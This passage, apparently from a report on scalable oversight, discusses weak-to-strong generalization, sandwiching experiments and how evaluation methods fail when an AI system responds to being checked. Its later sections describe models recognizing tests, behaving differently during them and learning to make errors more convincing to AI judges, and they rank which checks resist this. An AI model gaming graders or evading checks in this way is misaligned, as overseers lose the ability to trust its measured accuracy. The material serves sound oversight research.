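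A student model can outperform its teacher when the teacher's mistakes have no easily learned pattern. If a nurse mislabels X-rays at random, a model that can already recognize a collapsed lung can treat the wrong labels as noise. But if the nurse always mistakes one kind of old scar for active disease, the model can learn to make the same mistake. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors are for today's models. They add that their large models were trained on a lot of human writing about the tasks they tested, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

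Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student are closer in ability, but the gap between people and a superhuman system would be wide. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 examples did no better than its teacher. With 20,000 examples, it overtook the teacher early on and then got worse as training continued. As with debate training, a developer would need true labels to know when to stop training.

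The measure has the same limitation. Step 3 needs true labels for training, and all three models need them for testing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these labels will not exist for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Developers can therefore calculate the performance gap recovered only on tasks where weak supervision is unnecessary, and have to assume that a similar share would be recovered on other tasks.

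### Absent experts and superhuman systems

A clinic that buys an X-ray program makes the same kind of assumption. In both cases, evaluators validate a system or method where experts are available, then assume the result holds where they aren't.

| | Clinic without a specialist | System beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Who could supply the right answer? | A specialist who works elsewhere | Possibly nobody |
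| Where can evaluators validate? | In hospitals with specialists | On tasks that people can still grade |
| What must stay the same? | How the program's errors relate to the films and patients | How well the oversight method works as tasks get harder |
| How can they check that it did? | Fly in a specialist or run a laboratory test | A proof, an experiment or a later outcome, if the task allows one |
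| Might the system adapt to the check? | Rarely | Possibly |

The fourth row shows a large practical advantage for the clinic, which can run the last step of a sandwiching experiment whenever it can afford to hire a specialist for a week. For a superhuman task, there may be no one who can do that step.

The Kano study of AI advice to health workers works as a natural sandwiching experiment, although that was not its purpose. The health workers were the non-experts, and the physicians' independent care plans were the standard. The health workers followed the model's bad suggestions almost as often as its good ones.

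This may understate what weaker overseers can do, because the health workers had patients to treat and no method for questioning the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a judge with a single adviser, the arrangement that did worst in the debate experiments.

A future trial could add a critic that gives one short objection to each doubtful suggestion. The findings of Elasky and colleagues suggest that the critic would have to be better than the health workers at recognizing bad advice, and that the health workers would have to check its objections, for instance by examining the patient again. Specialists could score the results afterwards, so the trial would be a much more realistic test of scalable oversight than exam questions.

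### What if the system responds to the check?

Most of the statistical methods in earlier sections assume that a system makes the same errors whether or not anyone checks it. This is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, which cannot detect that a laboratory will test some of the patients. A more capable model may recognize a test and behave differently during it, and training can teach a model what its graders reward, as it did in the mathematics experiment.

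Corrections based on old error rates are among the first methods to fail. The AI judge from the Rogan-Gladen example accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, so it passes 66% of the answers from a system that is 60% accurate. Suppose the developer then trains the system on the judge's verdicts, and the system learns to make its mistakes more convincing. If the judge now rejects only 40% of them, the pass rate rises to 78%. With the old error rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 80%, although the system is still only 60% accurate.

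Estimates based on a model's own confidence have the same weakness, because training that rewards sounding sure can change what a given level of confidence means. Adding more AI judges offers limited protection, since their errors are correlated and an argument that fools one may fool the rest. A fixed set of test cases loses its value once a model can recognize them, and proxy outcomes become less reliable the more a system is optimized for them.

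Fresh expert checks on a random sample are much more reliable. In the example, experts would pass 60% of the sampled answers and the judge 78%, and prediction-powered inference would subtract the 18-point difference. This correction works regardless of why the judge was wrong. The evaluator should draw the sample from real use, after the system has answered, so that the system cannot prepare for the check. Partitioned supervision, in which specialists only rule out answers in their own fields, remains reliable for similar reasons if the evaluator chooses the specialists at random.

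Random checks still easily miss rare errors. They also need experts who can recognize a right answer and whom the system cannot persuade to accept a wrong one.

Consistency checks are still partly useful. A contradiction proves an error, intentional or not. But a system trained to avoid contradictions may become consistently wrong, so passing the check is then weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

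Computer-checked proofs and laboratory experiments are the most robust, because a persuasive explanation cannot make an invalid proof valid or a protein bind. But when the system producing the proofs has learned to get them accepted by any means available, it is even more important to have a second checker and a specialist who reads the formal statement.
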